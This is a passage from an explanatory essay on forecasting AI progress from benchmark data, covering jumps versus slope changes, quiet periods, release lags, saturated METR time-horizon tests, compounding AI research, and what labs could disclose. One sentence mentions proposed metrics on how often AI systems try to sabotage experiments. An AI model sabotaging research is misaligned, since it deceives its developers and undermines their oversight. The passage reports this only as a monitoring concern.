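| Line with occasional jumps | 13 | 7 to 21 |
| Line with jumps, plus doubt about the latest model | 13 | 4 to 28 |

The median barely moves, but the range more than doubles, mostly because the forecaster doesn't know whether the slope has changed. The next release will help to settle that. Most scored forecasts of AI progress have been too low, so the forecaster should be especially reluctant to trim the top of the range.

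The 10% is hard to estimate. It implies a jump about every three years. Epoch AI found one jump, when reasoning models arrived, in index data from 2022 to early 2026. One jump in four years is consistent with anything from one every 80 years to more than one a year. Jump sizes are also uncertain, and a heavy-tailed distribution would raise the top of the forecast range further. If the old trend of 12 points a year already included some jumps, the forecaster should lower the steady part of the forecast to avoid counting them twice.

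If each release has a constant 10% chance of being a jump, at least one jump is 96% likely over ten years and 30 releases. Someone who is confident that another jump will come within ten years and someone who expects the next release to be ordinary can both be right.

### Why a quiet period is weak evidence of a stall

With these numbers, almost three out of four years pass without a jump. The forecaster should therefore expect only ordinary releases in any given year, even if large advances keep coming.

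A gap with no release is only slightly more informative. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance that progress has stalled. A six-month gap might occur 40% of the time during a stall, but also 20% of the time during normal progress, when a security problem or an unusually long training run delays a release. After such a gap, the chance of a stall rises to only 18%.

A disappointing model is better evidence of a stall. The next model should gain nothing if progress has stopped, and 4 points if the old trend continues. A gain of 1 point raises the chance of a stall from 10% to 23%, and a second such gain raises it to 45%. But before concluding that progress has stalled, the forecaster should check whether luck inflated the last record. If 5 points of that record's 9-point gain were luck, progress at the old pace would produce no new record for eight months.

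A growing lag can also look like a stall. If the lag rises from three months to seven between two releases four months apart, the second model will be no better than the first. Buck expects competition to keep lags short for now, but thinks a company that pulled far ahead, perhaps because AI was speeding up its research, would feel less pressure to release its best models. Public models might then improve most slowly when the lab was making the most progress. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand it and react.

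### Where the method breaks down

All of these calculations need a measure that can still distinguish one model from the next. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this prediction was much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier.

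But METR's tasks had become too easy, and the 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress since the previous model, and the high end is well above Cotra's optimistic forecast for December. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also found Anthropic's own benchmarks increasingly saturated.

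If the typical surprise in the example were 6 points instead of 2, the next release would barely help the forecaster tell a doubled slope from a level jump. A gain of 8 points would multiply the odds of a doubled slope by only 1.25, instead of 7.4. The forecaster would need harder tests, because more scores on the same tests would help little.

AI that does research poses a different problem, because it could make the slope rise with every release. Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The table compares the old trend in the example with a slope that doubles once and with a case where each model helps the lab make the next gain 20% larger.

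| Total gain after | Old trend | Slope doubles once | Each gain is 20% larger than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |
| One year | 12 | 24 | 17.5 |
| Two years | 24 | 48 | 47.7 |

After two years, the compounding gains have almost caught up with the doubled slope, and the latest gain is about 12 points instead of 8. But the first compounding release is only 0.8 points above the old trend, well within the noise, so the most important case is also the hardest to recognize. To detect it early, a forecaster needs evidence about the research process, such as how much work AI does and how much more the lab achieves as a result. Even then, compounding isn't certain, because ideas may become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

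Finally, an accurate forecast of the index can still predict its effects badly. Suppose some job becomes worth automating at an unknown threshold between 20 and 40 points above the new model's score. If the slope has doubled and the threshold is 20 points away, the index will reach it in 10 months. If the new score was a fluke and the threshold is 40 points away, it will take 45 months. Testing models on the job itself would reduce the uncertainty about the threshold, which more data on the index can't do.

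### What labs could disclose

The labs have some of the missing information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed proposal for sharing it, with 14 metrics of how far AI has automated AI research and with what effects. Many of the metrics concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments, and would help little with this kind of forecast, but others would help a great deal. The table adds some disclosures beyond the 14.

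| Disclosure | What it would improve |
|---|---|
| Scores of every variant tested, and the number of failed attempts | The correction for selection |
| Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given performance (Chan and colleagues) | The choice between a level jump and a slope change |
| How the lab divides its computing power (Chan and colleagues) | The estimate of feedback from AI |
| The date when employees first used each model | The correction for release lag |
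| Scores of unreleased models | The correction for lag and the choice between a jump and a slope change |

The fall in required computation tracks progress most directly of the 14 metrics. It amounts to a yearly compute-equivalent gain. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting it for both training and running models. They consider this moderately to highly feasible, depending on whether companies would have to train new models to measure it.

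Tests of how well AI performs research tasks are easier to publish, but Chan and colleagues warn that companies could report the results selectively, such as by omitting weak ones. A lab could reduce this problem by naming the tests before it trains a model and then publishing every score.

They also suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. This would protect trade secrets, but totals can hide the change a forecaster is looking for. If five labs each progress at 12 points a year and one doubles its pace to 24, the average rises only 20%, to 14.4.

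According to Buck, the California law SB-53 already requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. This could shorten the lag for officials, but not for a forecaster who can't read the reports. Cotra reports that Anthropic also told investors in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

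Labs could also publish the models behind their forecasts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares two views of how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. The AI Futures Project's model seemed to require about an eightfold speedup, while Anthropic had mentioned a figure of 40 from its staff survey. With a gap that large, outsiders can't tell what a reported speedup of four or twelve means for overall progress. Redwood Research asks companies to explain their reasoning publicly, even informally, or let outsiders review it in private.

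Private review has limits too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR is concerned it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions like Anthropic's. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not depend on the company's goodwill. Lawmakers could then see the evidence behind METR's estimate, but other forecasters would benefit only if Congress published some of it.
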